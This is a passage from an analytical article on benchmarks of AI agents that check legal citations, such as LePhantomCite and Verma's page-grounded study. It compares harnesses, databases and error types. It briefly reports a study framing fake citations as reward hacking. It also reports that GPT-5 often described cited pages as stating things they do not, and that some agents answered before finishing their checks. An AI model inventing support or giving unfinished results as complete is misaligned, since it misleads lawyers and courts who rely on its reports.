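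| Case name mismatch | 57 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 49.1 |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 53 | 52.8 | 18.9 | 50.9 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| Misquotation | 42 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 64.3 | 42.9 | 31.0 |
| Misrepresentation | 131 | 83.2 | 60.3 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 45.8 |

GPT-5 and Gemini caught every error of the first two types, which a database lookup can reveal. The models differed more on the three types that require the text of the decision, partly because they used their steps differently. GPT-5 used 37% of its steps to search inside decisions it had already opened, while Qwen3-8B used 15% for such searches and almost half to look up citations. Despite those lookups, Qwen3-8B missed about half of the mismatches, which it could have caught by comparing the name in the excerpt with the name in the database.

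In Liu and colleagues' figures, four of these five agents had their lowest recall on wrong pinpoint pages, while the fifth, Qwen3.6-27B, did slightly worse on misrepresentation. These figures don't support their conclusion that misrepresentation is the hardest type for all systems.

LePhantomCite attributes the poor results on page errors mainly to missing page numbers. Many decisions have official page numbers only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, and about 20% of the decisions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The agents were told not to report a page error in such cases. GPT-5 followed this rule when it checked two quotations from Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter, cited to 130 S. Ct. at 608–09. It found both quotations in the decision but no page numbers, and a web search did not settle the question. It therefore did not flag the pages, which the brief had cited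 correctly.

But GPT-5 failed to catch 47% of the wrong pages, so missing page numbers are probably only part of the explanation. Some of the altered citations may also still be correct. If a brief cites page 514 for a general point and the altered version cites page 511, the court may well have made the same point on both pages. Liu and colleagues do not report checking for this.

### Invented reporters

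The perfect scores on non-existent citations are less impressive than they seem. A well-informed reader could reject 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 without looking anything up, because "Cal. Rptr. 4th" is not a real series. That citation also replaced a US Supreme Court citation, where a California series would look odd.

Invented reporters should also be easier for an agent to detect. CourtListener's lookup tool returns a different code for each kind of failure, according to *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the documentation from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. The code is 400 if the reporter is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422", and 404 if the reporter is real but the database has nothing at that volume and page, as with 1 U.S. 200. Free Law Project believes its software recognizes every reporter abbreviation in American case law, so a 400 is strong evidence that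 a citation is fake or badly garbled. A 404 is weaker evidence, because the database may be missing a real case.

Models usually invent cases in real reporters. Some of these fakes, like Varghese in Mata v. Avianca, use the reporter citation of another case, and LePhantomCite covers this type with its name mismatches. But the benchmark has no planted citations that combine a real reporter with a page where no case begins, which would produce a 404 when looked up.

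The researchers also left unchanged every citation that they could not find in CourtListener. As a result, when a lookup for a full citation in the benchmark returns a 404, the citation is almost always genuine. The benchmark therefore rewards agents for accepting such citations, and an agent that flags them loses precision. In a brief written with ChatGPT, accepting every citation that returns a 404 would let many fabrications through, so the benchmark's results on fabricated cases probably overstate how well the same agents would do on real filings.

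*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that a checker can easily miss a realistic fake. In the study, an automated judge assessed 31,980 citations in law, medicine and academic research. It settled 48.5% of the legal citations after a single lookup, compared with 31.8% of the academic ones, and it labeled 90% of the legal citations it settled that quickly "real". The study notes that one search may confirm that a case name exists without confirming the reporter citation attached to it, but does not establish how often this happened. LePhantomCite's agents had instructions to look up the reporter citation first, which is a better defense against this mistake, and GPT-5's perfect score on mismatches suggests that it can work.

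### Other clues in the text

A model may be able to detect some misrepresentations without knowing what the court held, because the altered sentence is odd in itself. In the altered Fletcher sentence, officials act "pursuant to" a ban on cruel and unusual punishment, which hardly makes sense, and the "private policies" example in the first table is clumsy. Such oddities may help explain how GPT-5 found 58% of all errors from memory.

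All 300 model-written holdings have the same format, a statement followed by "See" and a citation, and 86% of the statements are false. A checker that flagged every holding would get 100% recall and 86% precision on them without checking anything. If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, the holdings contain about a quarter of its errors. Liu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the holdings and the excerpts from briefs, so the effect on the results is unclear.

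The researchers checked whether a model could do well by accepting famous cases and flagging obscure ones. They compared how often other decisions had cited the altered and unaltered cases and found the same distribution for both, which ruled out this shortcut.

### Precision when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are bad. Liu and colleagues chose such a high share to balance the test, and they acknowledge that it does not reflect real documents.

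Precision would fall if the test items contained fewer errors. On the 390 items, GPT-5's agent found 265 of the 314 errors and made about 385 false flags. If the same items had only 31 errors, the agent would find about 26 of them at the same recall and still make at least 385 false flags, because there would be more good passages to flag by mistake. Precision would drop from 41% to about 6%.

The agent made a little under 0.3 false flags per citation, so a brief with 100 citations would give a lawyer or law clerk nearly 30 to clear. The longest brief in the researchers' collection has over 1,000 citations. They tested only excerpts and expect agents to be less efficient and less reliable on full briefs.

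### Typos in the original briefs

Some of the flags that first looked false were correct. Liu and colleagues had assumed that the original briefs contained no errors like those they planted. When they reviewed the GPT-5 agent's apparent false flags, they found 17 mistakes in the original text, including the "216 F.3d" for "276 F.3d" mentioned earlier. Another brief misspelled the Supreme Court case Plyler v. Doe as "Plyer v. Doe". A third misquoted "jurisdiction of all" civil proceedings as "jurisdiction over all".

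The researchers attribute all 17 to the original briefs, but one may be a planted error missing from the answer key. It replaces "so abstract and sweeping" with "so theoretical and broad", which is very similar to the synonym swaps that Qwen3-32B made for the benchmark.

They added the 17 mistakes to the answer key and made 22 other doubtful passages optional, so a model gets credit for flagging them but isn't penalized if it doesn't. Several of the optional passages involve differences of style, such as "factchecking" for "fact checking".

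The revision made the answer key more accurate, but it also favored GPT-5 slightly. The researchers reviewed only that agent's flags, so a typo that only Gemini flagged would still count against Gemini. They also reviewed only flags for non-existent citations, mismatches and misquotations, so human errors in pinpoint pages and holdings could still be labeled as correct. If the 6% rate of defective citations that Sobel, Liu and Park found in court filings applied here, about 60 of the test set's roughly 1,000 unaltered citations would be bad. Appellate briefs probably contain fewer errors than the average filing, but the true precision of all the agents may still be somewhat higher than the published figures.

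### The May and October results

In an earlier version of the study, from May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported 82.8% recall and a 60.5% F1 score for GPT-5's agent, compared with 84.4% and 55.0% in the October version. The F1 score fell because precision dropped from 47.6% to 40.8%. GPT-5's precision with a direct prompt fell by a similar amount, from 42.9% to 36.9%, so changes to the agent can't fully explain the drop. The answer key also seems to have changed, because the May percentages imply 331 errors in the test set instead of 314.

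The October scores are preferable because they are consistent with each other. GPT-5's October recall on the five error types combines to exactly the 84.4% in the main results. The May figures by type combine to about 77%, well below the reported 82.8%.

The largest change was in detecting wrong pinpoint pages, where GPT-5's recall rose from 18.2% to 52.8%. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had attributed the low May figure to a lack of access to page numbers rather than to the model's ability. But in October the model was still GPT-5 and its main source of decisions was still CourtListener. The October instructions explain how to read page markers in the text of a decision and tell the agent to report a quotation that appears on the wrong page. The May instructions do neither. The new instructions and markers are the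 most likely reason for the improvement, which would mean that many of the page numbers had been available in free sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall on wrong pages, however, rose only from 16.4% to 18.9%.

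## How the harness and the database shape a legal agent's accuracy

GPT-5 got better at catching wrong pinpoint pages between May and October, probably because its harness changed. Liu and colleagues built their harness for checking citations and published its instructions, so its effects are fairly easy to trace. They also tested Claude Code, a ready-made agent from Anthropic, which raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-5 but missed more errors.

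### The belief state

The Princeton harness calls the model twice per step. In the first call, the model receives the excerpt, its notes, the latest search result, its last five actions and the number of steps left, and picks one action. The harness carries out the action, and in the second call the model updates its notes.

Liu and colleagues call these notes a belief state. The notes list, in ordinary English, every case citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt. The model marks each item as correct, hallucinated or pending, and records which CourtListener decision it relates to. At the end, the agent returns the exact text of only the items marked as hallucinated, so any still pending are treated as correct.

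The design follows Bayesian optimal experimental design (BOED), a statistical method for choosing the experiment that should teach the most. Here each search is an experiment. The instructions tell the model to choose the action with the highest expected information gain, which is its present uncertainty minus the uncertainty it can expect to have after seeing the result:

Expected gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | result)]

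θ stands for the facts in question, such as whether a case exists. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is the average over the possible results. If a citation is equally likely to be real or fake, H is 1 bit, and a lookup that is certain to settle the matter is worth 1 bit. If the model is already 95% sure that a citation is real, the same lookup is worth only about 0.29 bits, so it should check the doubtful citation first. Repeating an identical lookup is worth nothing, because the result will be the same.

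The model returns an action and a short reason, without probabilities. It does not calculate the formula, which serves only as advice to look for new evidence where the doubt is greatest.

Liu and colleagues also tried Reflexion, an older framework in which a model writes comments on its own mistakes and uses them in later attempts. Reflexion lost track of its decisions about individual citations when the sequence of actions grew long. They say the belief state solved this problem by keeping the current verdicts available to the model at all times.

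### Eight actions and 30 steps

The agent has eight actions. The last column estimates how often GPT-5 used each one per excerpt, based on the published percentages.

| Action | What it does | Average uses by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | Finds the decision at a given volume, reporter and page in CourtListener | 3.9 |
| CourtListener search | Searches CourtListener by case name or other keywords | 1.2 |
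| Web search | Searches the open web | 1.3 |
| Open a decision | Downloads the full text from CourtListener | 3.0 |
| Search a decision | Looks for a phrase in the downloaded text | 5.7 |
| Read a decision | Shows selected lines of the text | 0.2 |
| Edit scratchpad | Saves extra notes | 0.0 |
| Think | Lets the model reason without searching | 0.0 |

The scratchpad is largely redundant because the belief state already holds notes, and the instructions include a warning that thinking brings no new information. GPT-5 therefore worked with six actions in practice.

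An agent has at most 30 steps per excerpt and, if it reaches the last one, must use it for its final answer. Checking a citation with a quotation takes at least three steps: looking up the case, opening it and searching for the quoted words. The other 29 steps are therefore enough for at most nine such citations, which is plenty for the typical excerpt, which has two, but not for the longest, which has 17. GPT-5 reached the limit on 29.5% of the 390 excerpts, or about 115. Since it averaged 15.3 steps overall, it must have averaged only nine or ten on the rest.

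### The search for 2006 WL 644442

One brief in the benchmark cites Walters v. Benedict College, 2006 WL 644442, a decision by a federal trial court in South Carolina. Lawyers use WL numbers, which are identifiers from Westlaw's own database, to cite decisions that no printed reporter contains.

GPT-5 began with CourtListener's citation lookup, which returned a 404 "not found" error. It then searched the web for the case name, court, docket number and Westlaw number together. The instructions advise against combining so many details in one query, but the search found a document from a 2014 federal case in Pennsylvania that cites Walters with the same docket and Westlaw numbers.

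Even so, the model's notes at step 17 listed the citation as pending because the web search had not found the decision itself. The model later linked the case to a docket on CourtListener, but a Google Scholar search found nothing. Its final notes, written after it had used all 30 steps, marked the citation as correct on the ground that Google Scholar might well lack an unpublished decision with only a Westlaw number.

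The verdict was right, but the evidence shows only that the case exists and has that number, not what the court decided. The Pennsylvania document is convincing partly because it dates from before chatbots. A 2025 brief citing the same number would be weaker evidence, because its author could have copied a fabricated citation.

The Mohawk example from the previous section shows how instructions can cause a false "not found". The brief cites the case in a short form, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09, and the instructions say to enter a citation exactly as it appears. The lookup treated 608 as the first page of a decision and returned a 404. GPT-5 then tried 130 S. Ct. 599, where Mohawk begins, and found the case. It probably knew the first page from training, so a model's memory can still affect its accuracy when it has search tools.

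### What CourtListener's lookup returns

Free Law Project (2024) introduced the lookup in April 2024 as a guardrail for people who use AI to write legal text. The database then held nearly ten million citations. It now holds 18,119,492, according to Free Law Project's documentation. The number of decisions is smaller because one decision can have several citations. Mohawk, for example, can be cited as both 558 U.S. 100 and 130 S. Ct. 599.

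The lookup accepts up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. A program called Eyecite finds the case citations, standardizes their abbreviations (576 US 644 becomes 576 U.S. 644) and checks each one against the database. For every citation, the user gets its position in the text, a status code and the records of any matching decisions.

Besides the 400 and 404 codes described earlier, the lookup returns 200 for a match and 300 for a citation that matches several decisions. For instance, "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York. Two of those series have a case at that page, Louis v. Steamboat Buckeye in Ohio and Fell v. Parke in Hawaii, so the lookup returns both.

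The lookup ignores the case name, so it can return a 200 for a citation that is partly wrong. For the planted mismatch Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338, it should return a 200 and the record of Cinel v. Connick. The agent has to compare the names itself, and it needs the text of the decision to check pinpoint pages and quotations.

One request to CourtListener can look up as many as 250 citations, but the Princeton agent looks them up one at a time. GPT-5 spent about a quarter of its steps on lookups. The harness could have sent the whole excerpt before the model's first step, which would have left more steps for reading court decisions.

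The larger problem is that CourtListener's coverage is incomplete. Liu and colleagues looked up all 27,949 distinct citations from the briefs they had collected, and CourtListener did not find 2,854 of them (about 10%). Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. CourtListener may have some of these decisions without those numbers, so a search by case name can succeed when a citation lookup fails. It has the text of many other decisions but not their official page numbers. It also does not show whether a later court has overruled a decision, so an agent that relies on it could approve a real, accurately quoted case that is no longer good law.

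### How agents interpret "not found"

An agent raises a false alarm when it flags one of the test set's 132 genuine but unlisted citations. The table shows how often each agent did so and the average number of web searches it made per excerpt, again estimated from published percentages.

| Agent | Genuine citations flagged | Share | Web searches per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 65.9% | 0.3 |
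| Qwen3.6-27B | 82 | 62.1% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 46.2% | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54 | 40.9% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 25.0% | 1.3 |
| Claude Code | 14 | 10.9% | Not reported |

Fourteen out of 132 is 10.6%, so the published 10.9% for Claude Code may be based on 128 citations.

These results fit only loosely with Liu and colleagues' view that weaker models take a missing record as a sign of fabrication while stronger ones look elsewhere. Qwen3.6-27B had the second-best F1 score of the five models in the Princeton harness, yet it flagged more of these citations than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. How often each model searched the web fits the results better, since the two models that flagged the smallest shares were also the two that searched most often. Five models are too few to prove that searching made the difference, but the pattern suggests a simple change to the harness, which could require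 a web search before an agent flags a citation missing from CourtListener.

GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources, such as CourtListener dockets or later opinions that cited the same decision. It searched for another 33 inconclusively and left them pending. It never checked the rest, often because they had an unusual format or came from a source such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. By subtraction, 26 went unchecked, although the total in the study's text would leave only 15.

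In a real filing, some of those 33 might be fake, and the agent's answer would not mention them. The harness could use the information already in the belief state to return the pending items as a separate list for a person to look up.

### Why GPT-5 missed errors

GPT-5's agent missed 49 of the 314 errors, and 47 of those were wrong pinpoint pages or misrepresentations. Liu and colleagues attribute 36.7% of the misses to the step limit and 30.6% to unreliable output, which works out to 18 and 15 errors. They give no cause for the other 16. They describe this analysis as covering only non-existent citations, name mismatches and misquotations, but GPT-5 missed only two errors of those types, so the percentages evidently cover all 49 misses.

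If a higher step limit had let the agent catch all 18 errors, recall would have risen from 84% to 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of those errors are hard to detect even with more time, and extra searches can produce more false flags.

Unreliable output includes answers in the wrong format, answers the agent gave before checking every citation, and quotations or holdings it never listed in its notes. Ordinary software could prevent some of these failures, for example by rejecting a badly formatted answer and requesting another, or by refusing a final answer while the agent still has items to check and steps left.

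The agent also wasted steps. GPT-5 repeated an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of the excerpts and an identical search within a decision in 26.4%, usually after the first attempt failed. In 8.2%, it found a passage, then searched for it again in slightly different words. When the second search failed, the model sometimes began treating a quotation it had already confirmed as doubtful.

The memory design may have contributed to this. The model is given only its last five actions, so a record of an earlier failed search is available only if the model wrote one down. It is instructed to record each item's status and the decision it relates to, but not specifically to list the searches it has tried. A harness could save every result and, when the model repeats a query, return the saved copy without using up a step.

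Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated searches in 14.1% of excerpts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-5, counting all three kinds of repetition. But Gemini also made fewer searches overall and more often flagged a citation that the lookup could not find, so its lower repetition rate does not necessarily mean a better check.

### Claude Code with Opus 4.8

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programming, and it has its own harness. Liu and colleagues ran it with the model Claude Opus 4.8 and gave it web tools and access to CourtListener through MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside software. Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* describes a server of this kind that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT use its data directly. These are the published scores, with approximate counts that the percentages imply:

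| | GPT-5, Princeton harness | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Errors missed | 49 | 123 |
| False flags | 385 | 65 |

Claude Code missed more than twice as many errors as GPT-5 but raised only about a sixth as many false alarms. For a brief with 100 citations, that would mean about five false alarms instead of nearly 30. Claude Code would also keep more of its precision when errors are rare. With a tenth as many errors in the same excerpts, its precision would fall to about 24%, compared with 6% for GPT-5.

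Which agent is better depends on the cost of a missed error. The F2 score is a variant of F1 that treats recall as twice as important as precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

By this measure, GPT-5 scores about 70%, ahead of Claude Code's 65%. A court clerk screening many briefs might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms. A lawyer about to sign a brief might reasonably accept GPT-5's extra false alarms, since a single fake case could lead to sanctions.

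The comparison does not show that Claude Code has the better harness. Opus 4.8 is a newer model than GPT-5, and Claude Code received the shorter prompt written for direct prompting, without the sections on updating beliefs and choosing actions. The researchers did not test Opus 4.8 with a direct prompt, so we can't tell how many errors it would have found without tools. To separate the effects, they would need to run both models in both harnesses with equivalent instructions.

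The number of searches probably doesn't explain the gap. Claude Code could make more tool calls than GPT-5, because it had a limit of 30 turns and could make several calls in each. But it averaged 15.4 calls per excerpt, almost the same as GPT-5's 15.3.

It also wasted some of those calls. About 21.5% of its CourtListener calls were invalid because it guessed tool names or formats from its training instead of first checking which tools were available. Exact repeats of earlier calls made up 7.4% of its calls. At 15.4 calls per excerpt, that is more than one repeat per excerpt on average. The 7.4% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 39.7% and 26.4%, which are shares of excerpts with at least one repeated call.

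### Claude Code's results by error type

Claude Code's reported recall on wrong pinpoint pages is 3.6%, with a margin of error of 14 points. The rate is probably right, although it looks like a misprint because the margin extends below zero, which is impossible for recall, and no other agent scored below 18%. Each of Claude Code's five rates corresponds to a whole number of caught errors in the May version of the answer key. Together they give 208 of 331, or 62.8%, which matches its published overall recall.

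The mistake is more likely in the margins of error. A rate of 2 in 55 should have a margin of about five points. The study gives margins of 14.0 points for pages, 7.9 for misquotations and 4.5 for misrepresentations. Each would fit the sample size of a different row, so they are probably in the wrong order.

This also means that Claude Code's scores seem to use the May answer key, while GPT-5's published scores use the October one. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5's May results by error type in their earlier summary, which allows a comparison on the same key:

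| Error type | Claude Code | GPT-5 in May |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 29 of 31 (93.5%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Case name mismatch | 57 of 68 (83.8%) | 66 of 68 (97.1%) |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 2 of 55 (3.6%) | 10 of 55 (18.2%) |
| Misquotation | 33 of 46 (71.7%) | 38 of 46 (82.6%) |
| Misrepresentation | 87 of 131 (66.4%) | 110 of 131 (84.0%) |

GPT-5 still found more errors of every type. But its May F1 score was 60.5%, so Claude Code led by about 8 points on that key instead of the 14 in the published October scores. The 8-point lead is an estimate because the May results are not fully consistent with each other.

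Claude Code's poor result on pages may be due to its tools. In October the Princeton agent had page markers such as "[page 846]", but Claude Code used different CourtListener tools, which may not have supplied them. Without markers, Opus 4.8 would have had little to compare a pinpoint page with.

The missed name mismatches are more surprising, because a single lookup can reveal them. Liu and colleagues observed that when CourtListener could not find a citation, Claude Code often searched for the decision's content instead. This helps with genuine Westlaw citations, since the database may include the decision without its Westlaw number, and it probably explains much of the low false-positive rate on unlisted citations. But they acknowledge that this search can confirm the case without showing that the citation number is correct.

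The same habit could make an agent miss planted errors that pair the right case name with another case's reporter citation. A search by name or content would find the named case, and an agent that stopped there would accept the citation. This could explain why Claude Code raised few false alarms and why it missed some errors, but Liu and colleagues did not analyze its individual misses.

### The case for open access to court decisions

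US judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. PACER, the federal courts' official records system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Liu and colleagues argue that this limits any checker, however good its model is. They want courts to provide free access to every reporter and to official versions of opinions, including page numbers.

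Liu and colleagues are mainly concerned about people who represent themselves in court. These litigants are the most likely to draft documents with AI and the least likely to have a Westlaw or LexisNexis subscription. Their share of the AI fabrications found in court filings has risen every year. Liu and colleagues expect that heavier sanctions alone would lead some of these litigants to give up using AI, while lawyers with subscriptions could continue to use it safely. They add that if responsible use requires a commercial database, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky.

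The benchmark only partly supports this argument. Liu and colleagues attribute two-thirds of GPT-5's misses to the step limit or unreliable output, which better access would not directly fix. The 33 unlisted citations that GPT-5 flagged make up less than a tenth of its false alarms. For this agent and these excerpts, a better harness would probably have helped more than a better database.

Database access matters more for a kind of fabrication that the benchmark leaves out, such as the fabricated case in Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive that carried another decision's Westlaw number. CourtListener usually cannot resolve Westlaw numbers, so a lookup would probably return a 404, as it did for the genuine Walters decision. A Westlaw subscriber could check the citation with one search, but anyone else would have to look for indirect evidence, as GPT-5 did for 30 steps.

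Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where CanLII, a nonprofit maintained by the Federation of Law Societies of Canada, offers free access to judgments from every jurisdiction. Its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In a 2025 decision, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario could therefore say that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". US courts cannot expect people without a subscription to check citations as easily.

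CanLII is much less useful for automated checking. When Liu and colleagues published their summary, CanLII did not allow automated agents to use its database, so a Canadian litigant could look up a case for free but could not have an open-source checker do it. A free American database could improve the results of agents like these only if it allowed automated searches.

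## Real cases that do not support the claim: two tests with the search step removed

Even with a complete and free database of decisions, an agent would still have to judge whether a decision's text supports the claim, which is a different skill from finding the text. An agent that misses a misrepresentation may never have opened the right decision, or it may have read the right passage and misjudged it.

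Two studies from 2026 removed the search step to test only the models' judgment. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma gave models the cited text and asked whether it supported the claim. Demir gave models a passage and a list of possible holdings, and sometimes removed the correct holding from the list.

### Three ways to spoil a good citation

Verma took real citations from two public collections, CLERC (US court opinions) and BriefMe (Supreme Court briefs). The study used only citations that directly support a legal rule and left out those that trace a lawsuit's history or give background. About 70% of the case citations in each collection qualified, which gave 2,064 from CLERC and 442 from BriefMe.

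Verma treated the original citations as correct and made bad ones in three ways. The Smith and Jones cases in the table are only illustrations.

| Change | Example | Why a model might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A different case | 984 F.2d at 943 becomes 910 F.2d at 346 | It seldom should, because the new case usually concerns another subject |
| A case from the same document | Smith, 500 U.S. at 105 becomes Jones, 450 U.S. at 220 | The opinion cites both cases, so their subjects may overlap |
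| A wrong page in the right case | 500 U.S. at 105 becomes 500 U.S. at 112 | The dispute is the same, and often the legal doctrine too |

BriefMe lacks the preceding paragraphs needed for the second change, so Verma made that change only in opinions. The third change requires a citation with a pinpoint page.

Each model received the paragraph, with the citation marked, and the text of the cited page. If the citation gave no page, the model received the whole decision. It then answered yes or no and explained why. Missing page numbers hampered the agents in LePhantomCite, but they can't explain any errors here because the model already had the text.

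Three legal analysts with litigation experience checked 23 citations from each collection. On average, they agreed with Verma's labels on 88% of the citations from opinions and 84% of those from briefs. Some altered citations may therefore still support the claim, and a model that accepts one loses credit unfairly. If 12% of the wrong pages did support the claim, a perfect checker would score 88% on those pages. The study doesn't report how often the analysts agreed with the labels on wrong pages alone, so the true share could be higher or lower.

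### Wrong cases and wrong pages

Verma tested thirteen models, one of them at two reasoning settings, for a total of fourteen configurations. They caught 93–100% of the swaps to a different case and 74–93% of the swaps within the same document, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs. The table shows the percentages for eight configurations. The first, second, third and fifth score columns are for opinions.

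| Model | Recall, different case | Recall, same document | Recall, wrong page | Recall, wrong page in briefs | False-positive rate | False-positive rate in briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 34.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 77.0 | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.6 | 90.2 | 48.5 | 64.0 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 82.0 | 13.1 | 14.4 |
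| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 44.3 | 64.6 | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 54.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 83.2 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 11.0 | 11.9 |

GPT-4o had the highest recall on wrong pages in opinions, but it also rejected more than a third of the good citations. Opus 4.6 had the lowest recall and the fewest false alarms, so its low recall may be due more to a high threshold for flagging citations than to poor reading.

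GPT-5.4 improved more clearly with reasoning. Its recall on wrong pages rose by 11 percentage points in opinions and 18 in briefs, while its false-positive rate fell slightly. It still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions.

All fourteen configurations did better on briefs than on opinions, by 12 to 26 points. Verma suggests that briefs make narrower claims, so a wrong page stands out more, but did not test this. The published percentages for briefs are consistent with a sample of only about 100 wrong pages, so a difference of a few points between two models on briefs is weak evidence that one is better.

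### Accepting the right topic

Verma examined the wrong pages GPT-5 had accepted and concluded that the model often treats a shared topic as support. In one example, a paragraph quotes In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a court reads a company's forecasts together with the warnings around them. The quotation, which says that statements must be analyzed in context, is on page 364. Verma changed the cited page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the text "explicitly says" a court must consider a misrepresentation in its context, although page 371 contains no such statement.

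For about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 gave an explanation that attributed to the page something the page does not state. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have little reason to doubt it.

Many of the altered citations followed a direct quotation. Among those GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have caught most of these errors without a language model. In the other 8%, the words appeared on the supposedly wrong page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept some of those citations.

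Some of the false explanations may come from the model's training data instead of the page it was given. In another example, GPT-5 accepted a wrong page of SEC v. Chenery Corp. and attributed to it the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement", which is on a different page of the opinion. If the phrase came from training data, training on a famous case could make a model worse at checking a page of it.

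Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, found a similar problem when models had the full opinion. Seven models had to decide whether the opinion supported, contradicted or did not address each of 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, although it had apparently helped to write the claims. Across all seven, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address.

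One of the hardest claims described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offense. Demir and Canbaz count accepting the claim as an error, because the description comes from the model's knowledge rather than the decision. A lawyer might reasonably accept it as a plain-English account of the statute, so the 15.4% probably includes some defensible answers.

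The 97% is compatible with Verma's much lower figures. Demir and Canbaz asked whether anything in an opinion supports a claim, and many of their false claims reversed what the court had decided. A wrong page usually does not contradict the claim, so the model has to notice that support is absent, which was also the harder task in the New York test.

### Page-grounded prompting

Verma then tried to correct these failures with a stricter prompt, called page-grounded prompting. Verma told the model to check that any quoted words appear in the supplied text, and to reject the citation if they don't. The model was also to judge the specific page instead of the case in general, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it could locate the words. Verma added an example of a citation to the wrong page of the right case.

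Recall on wrong pages rose for every model, by 10 to 28 points in opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs. False-positive rates rose too, by 1 to 25 points. The table shows six configurations before and after the change, in percent.

| Model | Recall, opinions | False-positive rate, opinions | Recall, briefs | False-positive rate, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 → 66.2 | 11.2 → 22.7 | 51.5 → 87.0 | 16.1 → 30.8 |
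| GPT-5 | 55.5 → 68.8 | 11.6 → 16.9 | 77.0 → 91.0 | 14.4 → 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8 → 73.2 | 13.1 → 19.5 | 82.0 → 89.0 | 14.4 → 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 → 51.5 | 4.1 → 5.1 | 54.0 → 77.3 | 5.4 → 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2 → 77.9 | 11.9 → 36.4 | 74.8 → 91.0 | 12.0 → 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 → 67.7 | 11.0 → 13.7 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 11.9 → 19.0 |

Suppose a document has 100 citations with page numbers, ten of them wrong, and the rates for opinions apply. With the original prompt, GPT-5 would catch five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about ten good citations. With the page-grounded prompt, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag 15. For Opus 4.6, switching to the page-grounded prompt would raise both the errors caught and the false alarms from about four to five.

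Verma concludes that the prompt made models more skeptical but not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-positive rate rose more than its recall, but not Opus 4.6. With the new prompt, Opus found as many of the wrong pages in briefs as GPT-5 had with the old one, while raising half as many false alarms.

GPT-5's recall rose by 14 points on citations with a direct quotation and by 11 points on those without one, so the gain did not come only from matching quotations.

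The false-positive rates seem to cover all the good citations, most of which give no page number, while recall on wrong pages covers only citations that give one. The study therefore does not show how often the stricter prompt led a model to reject a correct page, and the 100-citation example above may overestimate or underestimate false alarms.

### A multiple-choice test with the right answer removed

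Demir's test builds on CaseHOLD, a set of 53,137 multiple-choice questions drawn from US court opinions and introduced in *When Does Pretraining Help?* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2021). Judges often follow a citation with a short statement, in parentheses, of the cited case's holding. Each question leaves out that statement and offers it as one of five options. The other four are similarly worded holdings from other citations. A law student got 94% right.

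In one question, a court discusses whether the unauthorized use of a restaurant's name confused consumers, and cites CommScope v. CommScope. The correct option is a holding about a company that registered a name confusingly similar to the plaintiff's trademark. The wrong options are also about whether a plaintiff stated a claim, but in disputes over matters such as an insurance contract. A model can answer by choosing the option that fits the topic, without knowing what the court decided in CommScope.

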